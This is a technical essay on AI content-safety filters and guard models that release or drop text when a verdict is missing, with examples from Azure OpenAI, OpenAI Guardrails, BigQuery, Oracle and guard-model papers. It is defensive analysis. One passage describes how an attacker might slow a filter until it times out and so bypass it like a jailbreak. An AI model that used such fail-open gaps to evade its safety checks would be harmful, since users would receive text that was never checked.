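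Failures are normally rare. Google Cloud has reported that over 99.99 percent of rows succeed across BigQuery's language-model jobs, which still allows up to 1,000 failures in 10 million emails. It also reported that over 99.99 percent of queries finish without a failed row, so all the failures occur in fewer than 0.01 percent of queries. An operator could see no missing verdicts for months and then lose many in one run.

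BigQuery's `max_error_ratio` argument sets the largest share of processed rows that may fail before the whole query fails with a message describing the most frequent errors. At the default of 1.0, row failures stop the query only if no row succeeds. A query over 1,000 emails would finish normally even if 999 of the calls failed.

Google's documented example sets the limit to 0.05. The invented run has 40 failures out of 1,000, or 4 percent, so the query would finish and return 900 outputs without reporting the failures. With a limit of 0.03, it would fail and return nothing. The limit protects against an outage, but smaller numbers of failures still go through, and on a table of a million rows, up to 50,000 verdicts could go missing at 0.05. Setting the limit to 0 should reproduce Snowflake's old behaviour, with the same problem on large tables.

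When a query sets no optimization mode, as in the 0.05 example, `max_error_ratio` applies only if the query has no embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each text. Google's reference page appears to contradict the example, because it gives `MINIMIZE_COST` as the default mode and adds that `max_error_ratio` does not work in that mode. Google Cloud's *Optimize AI function costs with model distillation* explains that `MINIMIZE_COST` is the default only when the query has embeddings. Without them, BigQuery calls Gemini for every row and the limit applies.

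With embeddings, BigQuery uses Gemini to label a small sample of the rows, trains a much simpler model on those labels, and uses that model for most of the table. Google Cloud has described the simple model as a logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no predictions. If the model doesn't match Gemini's labels well enough, the query fails by default. Even when it does match, some rows may still go to Gemini, for instance because their embeddings are missing. Those calls can presumably fail and return NULL like any others, but no error ratio limits how many can fail. The mode needs about 3,000 rows for training, so it wouldn't suit the run of 1,000.

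Someone can trigger this mode without changing the query. A table can generate its own embeddings, and `AI.IF` then uses them automatically. An engineer who turns that feature on to speed up searches could move an existing safety query into a mode that doesn't support its error limit. Setting `optimization_mode` to `MAXIMIZE_QUALITY`, which always calls Gemini, should prevent this.

An engineer can find out which rows failed by using a related function, `AI.GENERATE_BOOL`, which returns the answer and any error details. Google also publishes scripts that retry failed rows until all of them succeed. For a safety filter, retrying helps only if the application has held those rows back in the meantime.

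### Oracle's default is FALSE, and LOTUS's is True

Oracle Analytics Cloud, a business reporting service, also has an `AI_FILTER` function, with a different rule. According to Oracle's *AI Filter Function*, it returns TRUE only when the model responds "yes" and FALSE for any other response, including a refusal, a garbled reply or "probably". This rule covers replies that the program can't use, whereas Snowflake and BigQuery return NULL when a call fails.

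A condition that can only be TRUE or FALSE has some appeal. *Time to Move on* (2026), a paper arguing that query languages should drop both nulls and the third truth value, points out that ordinary logic preserves a useful identity: the rows that meet a condition and the rows that meet its negation together make up the whole table. If 40 outputs get garbled replies, Oracle's function preserves the identity. Asking which outputs are safe returns 900, and negating the condition returns 100. In Snowflake, 40 outputs whose calls failed would be missing from both results, as they were from `WHERE safe OR NOT safe`. (The counts assume that the model answers the same way each time, which language models don't always do.)

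But Oracle's 100 outputs include 60 that the model judged unsafe and 40 on which it gave no usable answer, and no later query can separate the two groups. The paper cites as a precedent Tutorial D, a language by Date and Hugh Darwen that uses two-valued logic and represents missing information explicitly. Oracle's function uses the same logic but does not record which answers are missing.

LOTUS, an open-source Python library for querying tables with language models, has the opposite default. Its `sem_filter` function keeps the rows that satisfy a condition written in English. If the program can't parse the model's reply, it uses the value of a setting called `default` instead. The stable documentation gives this value as True, so the filter keeps a row when the verdict is unparseable. The newer documentation still lists the setting but no longer gives its value, so anyone using the library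 as a safety filter should set it explicitly.

True is a sensible default for a search because a person reading the results can discard a row that shouldn't be there but can't recover one that never appeared. When a filter releases text to users, no one discards the wrong rows before users see them.

Changing `default` to `False` creates a smaller problem. LOTUS can attach the model's raw replies to the results, but normally only for rows that pass, so an operator can't see the unparseable replies that caused rows to be dropped. Setting `return_all=True` keeps every row and adds the decision as a column, and adding `return_raw_outputs=True` also shows each reply.

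### "Is this safe?" and "Is this harmful?"

An engineer can write a release filter by asking the model whether a text is safe and keeping the texts that get a yes, or by asking whether it is harmful and negating the answer. Suppose the model answers both questions correctly for the 960 outputs it can judge. The other 40 produce failed calls in Snowflake and BigQuery and unreadable replies in Oracle and LOTUS, since those are the failures each system has a rule for. LOTUS's filter has no NOT operator, so the engineer sets `return_all=True` and keeps the rows whose decision is False.

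| System | Released by "Is this safe?" | Released by NOT "Is this harmful?" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Snowflake, old default (abort) | 0, with an error | 0, with an error |
| Snowflake, current default (NULL) | 900 | 900 |
| BigQuery, default (NULL) | 900 | 900 |
| BigQuery, `max_error_ratio` of 0.03 | 0, with an error | 0, with an error |
| Oracle (FALSE) | 900 | 940 |
| LOTUS, `default=True` | 940 | 900 |

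Oracle's function turns a garbled reply into FALSE, whatever the question. If the filter asks whether a text is safe, WHERE drops the 40 outputs. If it asks whether a text is harmful, NOT turns FALSE into TRUE and WHERE releases them. LOTUS does the reverse because it always substitutes TRUE. Returning NULL would withhold the outputs in both filters, because NOT leaves NULL unchanged and WHERE drops the row.

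The second wording may do worse in Oracle than the table suggests. Oracle's function treats a refusal as a no, so the negated filter releases the text. If refusals are more common on the worst texts, as they probably are in STORM's topic check, more than 10 of the 40 would be harmful.

It also matters whether the negation is in the SQL or in the English. These two Oracle conditions ask for the same thing:

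```sql
WHERE AI_FILTER('Is this text free of harmful content?', text, 'model'.'id')
WHERE NOT AI_FILTER('Is this text harmful?', text, 'model'.'id')
```

The first releases 900 outputs and the second releases 940. In LOTUS, the instruction "{text} is not harmful" releases 940, while asking whether the text is harmful and keeping the False rows releases 900. Moving a "not" out of a prompt to tidy it could therefore change what the filter does with every unreadable reply. Oracle's advice on writing questions covers clarity, length and labels but not which answer should lead to release. With Oracle's function, "yes" should always be the answer that releases the text.

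A vendor can cause the same reversal by changing the default. Google also sells AlloyDB, a PostgreSQL-compatible database with its own `ai.if` function. In mid-2025, Google Cloud documented that this function returned NULL when it couldn't find a clear answer in the model's output. Google Cloud's *Perform intelligent SQL queries using AI functions* now lists false for that case. If the function changed along with its documentation, a filter that uses "Is this safe?" would release 900 outputs both before and after the change, so its owner would notice nothing. A filter that negates "Is this harmful?" would go from 900 to 940. Someone who copied a negated filter from BigQuery to AlloyDB would encounter the same difference, even though the two functions have almost the same name.

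A NULL no longer keeps an output from being released when the query uses a join to look for violations and releases the outputs with no match. Joins are common. In Snowflake's customer data from July to September 2025, Liskowski and colleagues found that nearly 40 percent of queries with AI functions involved more than one table. Suppose a company keeps 20 content rules in a table and joins them to 1,000 outputs by asking a model whether each output breaks each rule. That takes 20,000 model calls if the database checks every pair. If one call in 10,000 fails, about two return NULL, and the join treats each as no match. An output that breaks only one rule is then released if the call for that rule fails. To prevent this, the company would have to store all 20 answers for each output and release it only if every answer is an explicit no.

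## Azure OpenAI and OpenAI Guardrails: filters that release the output when the check fails

When `AI_FILTER` or `AI.IF` fails on a row, the surrounding query determines whether the text is released. Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models, determines this before the application receives anything. If its content filter doesn't finish, the service sends the model's answer anyway, with an error attached. OpenAI's own Guardrails library does much the same by default. Both products report the missing verdict, but the failure goes unnoticed if the customer's code doesn't check for it.

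### An unfiltered answer with HTTP 200

When Azure's filter runs normally, a blocked prompt returns an HTTP 400 error, which is hard to miss because client libraries generally turn it into an exception. A blocked completion returns HTTP 200, the code for success, so the program has to check `finish_reason` to detect the block. The value is `content_filter` for a blocked answer, `stop` for a finished one and `length` for one that reached the length limit. If a program requests three answers in one call and the filter blocks one, the response is still a 200, and only the blocked answer is marked `content_filter`.

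If the filter is down or can't finish in time, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, the request completes without filtering and also returns HTTP 200. In Microsoft's example `finish_reason` is `length`, as it could be for any answer that passed. The only sign is an error object further down:

```json
"finish_reason": "length",
"content_filter_results": {
  "error": {
    "code": "content_filter_error",
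    "message": "The contents are not filtered"
  }
}
```

Microsoft described this behaviour in almost the same words in October 2024, and the wording still stood in April 2026. The only real change is the name of the object, which used to be `content_filter_result`, without the final "s".

Microsoft's newer guides to guardrails in Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, cover how to create, assign and test a guardrail but not what happens when one fails to run. The older rule presumably still applies. The guides do describe another way for an output to go unchecked. Some controls still in preview, such as the one that tests whether an answer is grounded in the supplied documents, don't yet work for agents. An operator can still apply a guardrail containing one of these controls to an agent, but Microsoft warns that the control will have no effect.

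### Code that misses the error

An application can miss `content_filter_error` in at least two ways. Here `choice` is one answer from the response:

```python
# A: reads only finish_reason
if choice["finish_reason"] != "content_filter":
    release(choice)

# B: reads the verdicts, and counts a missing "filtered" as False
results = choice.get("content_filter_results") or {}
if not any(r.get("filtered", False) for r in results.values()):
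    release(choice)
```

Version A never checks for the error. Version B checks the verdict for each category, but after an outage the only entry in `results` is `error`, which has a code and a message but no `filtered` field. The code substitutes False for the missing field, finds nothing filtered and releases the text. In the invented run of 1,000 outputs, where the filter blocked 60 and timed out on 40, both versions release 940, including those 40.

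One extra test brings either version down to 900:

```python
if "error" in results:
    hold(choice)
elif choice["finish_reason"] != "content_filter":
    release(choice)
```

Microsoft recommends this test in the overview's list of best practices, but its tutorial on content filtering for .NET, a Microsoft programming platform, leaves it out. The tutorial's sample program prints the completion unless the call throws an exception, and a filter outage doesn't throw one. Other companies' tools can have the same gap. Pydantic, which makes a Python framework for building agents, offers a feature that raises an error when `finish_reason` is `content_filter`. This catches a blocked answer but misses an unfiltered one, which ends with `stop` or `length`.

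The extra test for an error can also fail. *Azure OpenAI Content Filter Result is always content_filter_error* (henry_coding101, 2025), a post on Microsoft's community forum, includes a live response from a developer's application. Azure's classifiers didn't recognise a Cantonese term for wrist-cutting, so the developer had put it on a custom blocklist. The blocklist stopped prompts containing the term, but an answer containing it came through with `finish_reason` set to `stop`. The error was in an object with the old name, `content_filter_result`, and the object with the current name was empty. A program that looked for the error only under the current name would have released the answer.

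Azure had checked the prompt of that request and returned a verdict for every category, so only the completion went unchecked. According to the post's title, the error occurred every time, which sounds more like a persistent fault than a brief outage. None of the replies identified the cause. The text did no obvious harm, because the model had misread the term and explained how people clap their hands. But without the check, Azure let through the term that the developer had told it to block.

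Testing for both names would fix this case. A sturdier method is an allow rule, which requires an explicit verdict in each category:

```python
NEEDED = ("hate", "sexual", "violence", "self_harm")

if all(results.get(c, {}).get("filtered") is False for c in NEEDED):
    release(choice)
```

Without the list of categories, the code would check only the entries present in `results`, and an empty object would pass for the same reason that SQL's `ALL` is true for an empty list. An application that relies on a custom blocklist should add it to the list of categories as well.

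An allow rule has a cost on Azure, because the service gives explicit verdicts only if annotations are on. Without them, a response that passed every check may contain no moderation details at all, and the rule would withhold it. The four kinds of response compare as follows:

| Response from Azure | Reads only `finish_reason` | Adds the test for `error` | Requires explicit verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
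| Passed, with annotations | releases | releases | releases |
| Passed, without annotations | releases | releases | withholds |
| Unfiltered, error under the current name | releases | withholds | withholds |
| Unfiltered, error under the old name | releases | releases | withholds |

An engineer who forgets to turn on annotations would find out in the first test, when no answer appeared, but the mistake in the bottom row could go unnoticed for as long as the application runs.

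### Text that appears before its verdict

Many chat products stream an answer, sending it piece by piece as the model writes it. By default, Azure holds each chunk until the filter has checked it. Customers can switch to Asynchronous Filter mode, in which Azure sends each token immediately and the verdicts later in separate messages. All text then reaches the user while its verdict is still unknown, even when nothing has failed.

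Microsoft's *Content streaming* guarantees that Azure will signal a violation within about 1,000 characters of the offending text and then stop the stream. In a sample on the same page, a user asks for the lyrics to "Hey Jude". Azure streams the words, then sends a message that rates characters 65 to 1,056 safe for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. The next message covers the same characters, reports protected material and ends the stream. By then the application has received about 990 characters of the song. The first message was correct about its four categories, but a program that took it as the final verdict would have been wrong.

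Azure's `check_offset` counter gives the position up to which moderation is complete. It stays at 65 through both messages, so a program that watched it could have detected that the verdict was still open. In a second sample, which answers "What is color?", the message with `finish_reason` set to `stop` arrives before the last verdict, so a program that stops reading there misses that verdict. Even the final message leaves `check_offset` at 506, although its verdict covers text up to 571, so a program that waited for the counter to reach the end of the text might wait forever.

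Microsoft recommends that applications hide text after a late warning. Hiding it limits the harm when the text is on a screen, although the user may have already read or copied it. It doesn't help if another program has already acted on the text, for instance by running a command.

Missing verdicts are harder to spot in this mode because the application is designed to wait for them. When a stream's `content_filter_results` is always empty, Microsoft advises checking that annotations are on and that the API version is recent enough. Those are likely causes, but the object in the forum post was empty because the completion had not been filtered, and an engineer following the advice wouldn't think to check for that.

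Microsoft recommends the default mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, and the asynchronous mode for products such as internal developer tools and writing assistants. Its Customer Copyright Commitment promises to defend customers against copyright claims, but Microsoft warns that this might not cover material flagged late as protected. Customers who use the asynchronous mode therefore take on some of the legal risk as well as the safety risk.

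Engineers may not see these warnings before they turn on Asynchronous Filter, which became available to all customers in 2024, according to Microsoft's *What's new in Azure OpenAI Service*. *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for the popular toolkit AI SDK, suggests the setting to fix text that arrives slowly and in big chunks, but doesn't mention the trade-off. Users probably notice the chunks more than the delay, since Microsoft estimates that a guardrail adds only 50 to 100 milliseconds at each point where it checks. An application can often smooth the display without giving up the check.

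Amazon offers the same choice on Bedrock, its service for running models. According to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, Bedrock scans chunks before sending them by default, but customers can choose an asynchronous mode that sends them before scanning them.

### OpenAI Guardrails and the meaning of "fail-safe"

OpenAI Guardrails is a library for Python and TypeScript that developers use in place of the ordinary OpenAI client. The developer lists the checks in a configuration file, and the library runs them before the model call, alongside it or on the finished answer. If a check finds a violation, it triggers a "tripwire" and the library raises an exception, which the program can catch to withhold the text.

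A check that can't run triggers nothing. According to OpenAI's *Quickstart*, its result is `tripwire_triggered=False` by default, and the program carries on. A developer can ask for an exception instead:

```python
client = GuardrailsAsyncOpenAI(
    config="config.json",
    raise_guardrail_errors=True,   # the default is False
)
```

In the default mode, False can mean that the check found nothing or that it never ran. Like Oracle's negated `AI_FILTER`, this mode releases the text after a failure.

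OpenAI's example of a failure is an invalid model name. A timeout may affect one request in thousands, but if a developer mistypes the name of the model behind an output check, every call to that check fails until somebody corrects it. With no other check in place, all 1,000 outputs in the invented run go out, including the 70 harmful ones. The application seems to work, and tests won't reveal the problem unless they include a text that the check should stop. A name that was right at launch can also become invalid when the provider retires the model.

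With `raise_guardrail_errors=True`, the first request after the typo fails with an exception. The quickstart's sample code catches only `GuardrailTripwireTriggered`, the exception for a violation, so a developer who turns on this setting probably needs a second handler for errors in the check itself. Without one, the program crashes instead of showing a polite message, but it still withholds the text.

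The default also affects later turns of a conversation. OpenAI advises developers to add a message to the conversation history only after the guardrails pass, so that a blocked message doesn't go back to the model on every turn. But the sample code treats the absence of an exception as a pass, so when the check itself fails, the message still enters the history and the program sends it again with each new question.

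OpenAI calls the default "Fail-Safe Mode" and the strict setting "Fail-Secure Mode". Security engineers would usually expect "fail-safe" to mean the opposite, because they are protecting a system or its data, and the safe result of a failure is that nobody gets in. Their principle of fail-safe defaults is to deny access unless something has explicitly granted it.

OpenAI's terms "fail-safe" and "fail-secure" suit electric door locks better than guardrails. When the power goes out, a fail-safe lock opens and a fail-secure lock stays shut. Opening is the safe choice for a door because people inside may need to escape a fire. A guardrail exists because the text might be dangerous, but a developer who picks the fail-safe mode gets the one that releases unchecked text. "Fail open" and "fail closed" avoid this problem because they describe only what the filter does.

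### Flags that mark a skipped check

The library does keep a record of the failure. OpenAI's *Types* lists a separate field in each result, `execution_failed`, along with the exception that caused the failure. The two fields together distinguish all three verdicts:

| Verdict | `tripwire_triggered` | `execution_failed` |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | False | False |
| Unsafe | True | False |
| Unknown | False | True |

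OpenAI's *Guardrails* explains that an application can read the results through `response.guardrail_results` and hold the text if any check failed. It can also decide check by check. A bank might continue when the check for off-topic questions fails but hold the answer when the check for personal data fails. The strict mode is simpler but gives the developer less control.

The field defaults to False, so it is only as reliable as the check that sets it. If a custom check catches its own network errors and returns `GuardrailResult(tripwire_triggered=False)`, the result is identical to a clean pass. Strict mode probably wouldn't help, since the TypeScript edition of OpenAI's *Types* explains that the setting relies on these same fields. Gemini CLI's policy check has a similar fault, because it returns an ordinary `ALLOW` after an error. OpenAI's library does reject a Python result that reports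 a failed execution without including the original exception.

Mend, an application security company, has a guardrails library with the same two modes and the same "fail-safe" label. Mend's *Error handling* is clearer about the consequences because it shows the whole result of a failed check, with `execution_failed=True` beside `enforcement_triggered=False`. It tells developers to inspect `execution_failed` if they need to react. OpenAI's quickstart mentions only the tripwire value, so a developer who reads no further wouldn't know that a second field exists.

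A product can also log its verdicts and still skip checks. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway to many companies' models, has a logging-only mode that never blocks anything. In this mode, it logs each verdict, including those that would have blocked the call, and counts them in a monitor. But by default, it doesn't scan the response if the input scan hits an error or returns a verdict that would have blocked the call. An error can therefore leave both the input and the response without a verdict, and an operator may have no scan of the responses to the prompts that looked most dangerous.

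AISIX's unchecked Files routes are worse than any of these for an operator, who has no marker to search for.

A good flag doesn't help if the monitoring discards it. KQL Search's *Agent Content Safety Filter Hits*, a ready-made query for the logs of Foundry agents, lists texts that the filter flagged. It first removes records whose filter result is empty. If a missing verdict leaves that field empty, as one did in the forum post, the query removes the output before checking for flags. An operator who used the query to measure the filter's health could see fewer hits during an outage and conclude that users were behaving better.

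### Should a filter outage stop every user?

The main argument for releasing the text is availability. If the model and the filter each work 99.9 percent of the time and fail independently, an application that needs both is down for about 17.5 hours a year, compared with 8.8 hours if it can continue without the filter. Azure applies its filter to almost every model it sells directly, so withholding text whenever the filter fails could let one faulty component cause an outage for thousands of unrelated businesses.

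Such a rule would mostly withhold harmless answers. If an application sends 10,000 answers an hour and one in 10,000 is harmful, failing closed through the filter's 8.8 hours of downtime withholds about 88,000 answers to stop about nine harmful ones. That is probably a bad trade for a tool that drafts marketing copy. It may be a good one for a service used by teenagers in distress, although an unavailable service can hurt those users too.

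Another argument for Azure's design is that Microsoft doesn't know what the application is for. Returning the text with an error attached leaves the choice to the customer, who can fail closed by adding one test. If Azure returned only an error, a customer who wanted the text couldn't get it.

This works only for customers who know they have a choice. The overview mentions the outage after many ordinary cases and describes no setting that would make the service withhold the text. A customer who does nothing gets a filter that fails open. OpenAI's library has such a setting, but it is off by default, and the availability argument is weaker there because the library's own example of a failure is a typo. Stopping the application on a typo delays development by a few minutes, whereas continuing could leave the check not working for months.

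The figure of nine harmful answers also depends on users behaving the same way during an outage as at other times. Someone who keeps trying forbidden prompts would notice when they started to work, and could send many more before the filter came back. An attacker might also look for text that makes the filter too slow to finish, which under Azure's rule would have the same effect as a jailbreak. It isn't clear whether anyone can do this reliably.

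There is little evidence that any of this has hurt people. Microsoft documents that Azure will release unfiltered text but doesn't report how often this happens. The forum post shows the error in a live response, but the answer was harmless. No clearly concerning misuse was found in the eleven months that Anthropic's contractor platforms ran without bioweapon filters either, but those users were mostly people paid to do a job, which can't be assumed of a public chatbot's users.

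A company that uses Azure can measure the rate for its own traffic by counting the responses that contain `content_filter_error`, under either name. The count is the number of answers a fail-closed rule would have withheld, and the company could read a sample of them to see whether any should have been withheld.

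## Guard models whose verdict cannot be parsed

Azure's content filter and OpenAI's Guardrails library both leave a record when a check fails to run. A guard model can run normally and still give the program no verdict, because the model answers in text and the program needs True or False. The code that converts the text is often only a few lines long, and one of those lines determines what happens to replies it can't interpret.

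### From a reply to a boolean

A simple version has four steps:

```python
prompt = TEMPLATE.format(policy=POLICY, text=output)       # template
reply = guard.generate(prompt, max_new_tokens=256)         # generation
match = re.search(r"verdict: (safe|unsafe)", reply)        # match
is_safe = match.group(1) == "safe" if match else True      # fallback
```

The template puts the safety policy and the model's output into one prompt. The guard model generates a reply, and the program searches it for a verdict. If the search finds nothing, the program falls back to `True`. If the guard model writes an uninterpretable reply for each of the 40 unknown outputs in the invented run of 1,000, this code releases 940 outputs. Changing the last `True` to `False` reduces that to 900.

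The template can fail when the text is too long. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) describe a small Russian and English guard model whose prompt starts with the policy and ends with the text under review. They warn that a wrapper that shortens long prompts would cut off the text if it cuts from the right, or the policy if it cuts from the left. Their own code doesn't shorten anything, but when they buried a harmful request under about 80,000 tokens of filler, the model labelled it safe. The fallback can't help in such cases because the reply looks like a normal verdict.

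A guard model may refuse, run out of tokens before it reaches the verdict, or write something other than a verdict. *ThinkGuard* (2025) reports that, among older guard models, Llama Guard 2 sometimes added repeated and erroneous labels after its answer, and Aegis Guard, which is built on Llama Guard, wrote about unrelated politics.

Parsing can fail even when the model's verdict is clear. The code above doesn't match "Verdict: Safe" because of the capital letters. It also takes the first verdict it finds, so if a model's written reasoning includes "a recipe for explosives would get verdict: unsafe, but this is a cake", the code marks the cake as unsafe. Searching for just the word "safe" is worse, since "unsafe" contains it.

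Some parsers check for refusals separately. The one in *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on biosecurity screening for AI agents, searches the reply for nine phrases such as "i cannot" and "i won't". If it finds one and the reply has no opening brace, it records a refusal. Otherwise it parses the text from the first opening brace to the last closing brace as JSON (a standard format for structured data) and accepts a verdict of allow, flag or refuse. If no step produces a verdict, it records null. A refusal worded differently can therefore be recorded as null. One of the paper's experiments counts null as a lenient answer, so a low detection rate there may partly reflect unreadable replies.

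### Reading the probabilities instead

A program can avoid parsing by looking at the probabilities from which the model would pick its next word. Google designed its ShieldGemma guard models for this: the prompt asks whether a text breaks a rule, and the score compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". HiveTraceGuard-Pro does the same with "safe" and "unsafe", each of which is a single token in its vocabulary. If ℓ(safe) and ℓ(unsafe) are the raw scores, or logits, that the model gives those two tokens, then

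P(unsafe) = exp(ℓ(unsafe)) / (exp(ℓ(safe)) + exp(ℓ(unsafe)))

The program reports unsafe if this probability is above 0.5. It needs only one pass through the model and always gets a number if that pass finishes. Oblakov and colleagues found that the model's most likely next token was one of the two labels for all 2,777 English test inputs, so reading probabilities and generating text gave the same verdicts.

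However, the formula leaves out every other token, which can hide a missing verdict. Suppose a model gives "safe" a probability of 2 percent, "unsafe" 1 percent, and words that begin a refusal the remaining 97 percent. P(unsafe) is one third, so the program reports safe. P(unsafe) would also be about one third if the model gave "safe" 67 percent and "unsafe" 33 percent. A text parser would have received the refusal and could have detected it.

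*Unread or Unenforced?* (2026), a study of content guards, includes a guard that writes two newlines before its verdict. When the researchers read the probabilities at the first output position, the two labels had almost no probability there. The guard therefore appeared to block nothing, though it actually blocks almost everything. The researchers now report the average combined probability of the two labels for each run, and treat a value well below 1 as a formatting failure.

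An average can reveal a broken setup, but it's a weak check for a live filter. If the labels have all the probability on 960 outputs and none on 40, the average is still 0.96. A filter can apply the same test to each output:

```python
p = softmax(logits)                    # over the whole vocabulary
mass = p[SAFE] + p[UNSAFE]
if mass < 0.9:
    verdict = "unknown"
else:
    verdict = "unsafe" if p[UNSAFE] > p[SAFE] else "safe"
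```

The cutoff of 0.9 is arbitrary, and a developer would have to tune it. The test also doesn't catch outputs where the model splits its probability almost evenly between the two labels, because a 51 to 49 split still has a mass of 1. A developer who wants to hold those outputs needs a second cutoff around 0.5. The method works best with models that answer immediately. A model that reasons first puts its verdict at a different position each time, so the program has to find the verdict in the text before it can read the probabilities.

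### Safe by default, or unsafe by default

*CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) compares its own safety judge with existing ones, including x-Guard, a multilingual guard model. In this setup, a translation model first turns the prompt into English. x-Guard then writes a label and a category code from O1 to O12 between tags. If the tags are incomplete, the parser searches the whole reply for a category code. If there is no code and the reply is a long, educational analysis, the parser returns safe.

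This makes some sense, since a guard model that discusses a harmless text at length has no hazard to name. But a guard model that answers a harmful question instead of classifying it could produce the same sort of reply. The system prompt forbids x-Guard to answer the user, which suggests that this is a known risk.

x-Guard detected none of the 50 attacks in one of the test sets, although human experts had confirmed that all 50 succeeded. It's tempting to blame the fallback, but Suleymanov and colleagues don't report how often the parser used it. x-Guard also saw only the prompts and not the harmful responses, and the translation step cut each prompt to 512 tokens. A model that simply wrote "safe" 50 times would have scored the same. The zero describes the whole setup, and a reader can't tell how much of it to attribute to the model.

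Other models in the same comparison had different fallbacks. The researchers ran ShieldGemma as a text generator and labelled anything other than yes or no as unknown. For the judge JailJudge-guard, they regenerated a malformed reply up to 20 times and then fell back on matching refusal phrases. Part of the difference between two models' scores could therefore come from how their replies were parsed.

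*PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) takes the opposite approach to x-Guard's parser. It is designed to stop programmers from accidentally sending passwords, personal data or company secrets to an AI coding agent. It intercepts each prompt and sends it to a classifier, normally OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, along with a 106-line policy in plain English. The classifier has to return a JSON object with a decision of ALLOW, BLOCK or REVIEW. PolicyGuard's stated rule is to block the prompt if the classifier takes longer than 10 seconds, the API returns an error, the reply isn't valid JSON, or the decision isn't one of those three. The reasoning is that a blocked prompt only inconveniences a programmer, while a leaked secret can't be recalled.

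The researchers wrote 2,000 synthetic prompts and kept 927 for a single final test. PolicyGuard blocked or sent to review 355 of the 368 prompts it should have stopped (96.5 percent). It wrongly stopped 17 of the 559 harmless ones (3.0 percent). It made no mistakes on a separate set of 217 prompts.

Only 834 of the 927 replies were valid JSON. Under the stated rule, PolicyGuard should have blocked the other 93 prompts. Instead, the researchers recovered decisions from those replies with "fallback extraction", which they don't describe further. If the 93 had the same mix of prompts as the whole test, about 56 were harmless, and blocking them would have raised the false positive rate from 3.0 percent to about 13 percent. The published figure therefore seems to come from a more forgiving parser than the one in the design. The paper reports no test in which the classifier timed out or the API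 failed. Half the replies took under 0.7 seconds and 95 percent took under 2.4, so timeouts were probably rare.

Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail library, which wraps many guard models in one interface, blocks an unparseable reply and also records why. According to *WildGuard*, the library's page on a guard model of that name, the model reports separately on whether the request is harmful, whether the response is a refusal and whether the response is harmful. If the verdict on the request is missing, or the verdict on a response that the program asked about, the wrapper returns:

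```python
valid = False
extra = {"parse_failure": True}
score = None
```

A program that reads only `valid` withholds the text, while one that also reads `extra` can distinguish the 40 unreadable replies from the 60 unsafe verdicts. The wrapper for *gpt-oss-safeguard* has the same fallback and also instructs the model to end its reply with `VIOLATION` or `SAFE`, so the parser has a fixed place to look. The library's Llama Guard wrapper, however, counts any reply without the word "unsafe" as valid, so a developer who switches from WildGuard to Llama Guard, perhaps by changing one line, replaces a filter that fails closed with one that fails open.

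| Parser | Result for a reply it can't interpret | Recorded separately? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x-Guard, as Suleymanov and colleagues ran it | safe, if the reply is a long analysis without a category code | not described |
| any-guardrail's Llama Guard wrapper | valid, unless the reply contains "unsafe" | no |
| ShieldGemma, as Suleymanov and colleagues ran it | unknown | yes, as its own label |
| PolicyGuard, as designed | block | not described |
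| any-guardrail's WildGuard wrapper | `valid=False` | yes, `parse_failure` |

Like the LOTUS library's default of True, the fallbacks in the top two rows become dangerous when somebody copies the parser into a filter that releases text.

### How often the verdict is missing

Papers on guard models seldom report how many replies their parsers couldn't read. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a benchmark of 33 guard models and general-purpose models used as judges, gives the most detailed counts. It classes a reply as having no verdict if the reply is a written refusal, it stops too early, no program can parse it, or the provider returned an error. The table combines some of the *BELLS-O* rates with those from other 2026 papers.

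| Model | Test | No usable verdict | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-20b | jailbreaks and prompt injections | 24.9% of 21,277 | Waibl and colleagues |
| gpt-oss-20b | ordinary harmful and benign prompts | 19.7% of 1,400 | Waibl and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | jailbreaks and prompt injections | 10.3% of 21,277 | Waibl and colleagues |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | PolicyGuard's final test | 10.0% of 927 (invalid JSON) | Park and colleagues |
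| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | ordinary harmful and benign prompts | 0.64% of 1,400 | Waibl and colleagues |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B v3 | responses from the Aegis-2.0 dataset | 4.2% of 852 | Oblakov and colleagues |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B v3 | BELLS-O responses | 0.46% of 1,300 | Waibl and colleagues |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | BELLS-O responses | 0.08% of 1,300 | Waibl and colleagues |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 44 datasets | 3 of 77,643 | Oblakov and colleagues |

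Most specialised guard models almost always give a verdict. In BELLS-O's tests of ordinary content moderation, 32 of the 47 combinations of model and dataset produced a label for every prompt. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) gave its judge a fallback label of "unknown" but never used it in 9,000 generations per model.

The rates also depend on the parser and the prompt as much as on the model. The reported rates for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b are 0.64 percent and 10.0 percent, and they probably differ in part because PolicyGuard requires a JSON object with a decision and a list of categories. Under the same policy, all of Claude Haiku 4.5's replies to PolicyGuard were valid JSON, but only 84.5 percent of Llama 3.1 8B's were. A developer therefore has to measure the rate with the production prompt and parser rather than take it from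 somebody else's benchmark.

Waibl and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b five times on the same 1,400 prompts at temperature 0, which is meant to make a model's answers repeatable. The number of prompts without a verdict still varied between 260 and 299, so retrying may recover a few of the missing verdicts, but not most of them.

### What the fallback does to a measured harm rate

Researchers and safety teams use the same verdicts to estimate how much harmful text a model produces and how well a classifier detects it. They too need a rule for missing verdicts. The invented run contains 70 harmful outputs, so its true harm rate is 7.0 percent, and every safe or unsafe verdict is correct. The three possible rules give these results:

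| Unknown verdicts count as | Measured harm rate | Share of harmful outputs detected | False positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | 6.0% (60 of 1,000) | 85.7% (60 of 70) | 0% |
| Excluded | 6.25% (60 of 960) | 100% (60 of 60) | 0% |
| Unsafe | 10.0% (100 of 1,000) | 100% (70 of 70) | 3.2% (30 of 930) |

None of them finds 7.0 percent. Counting unknown verdicts as unsafe also inflates the detection rate. A guard model that wrote only gibberish would score 100 percent on a test set that contains only attacks.

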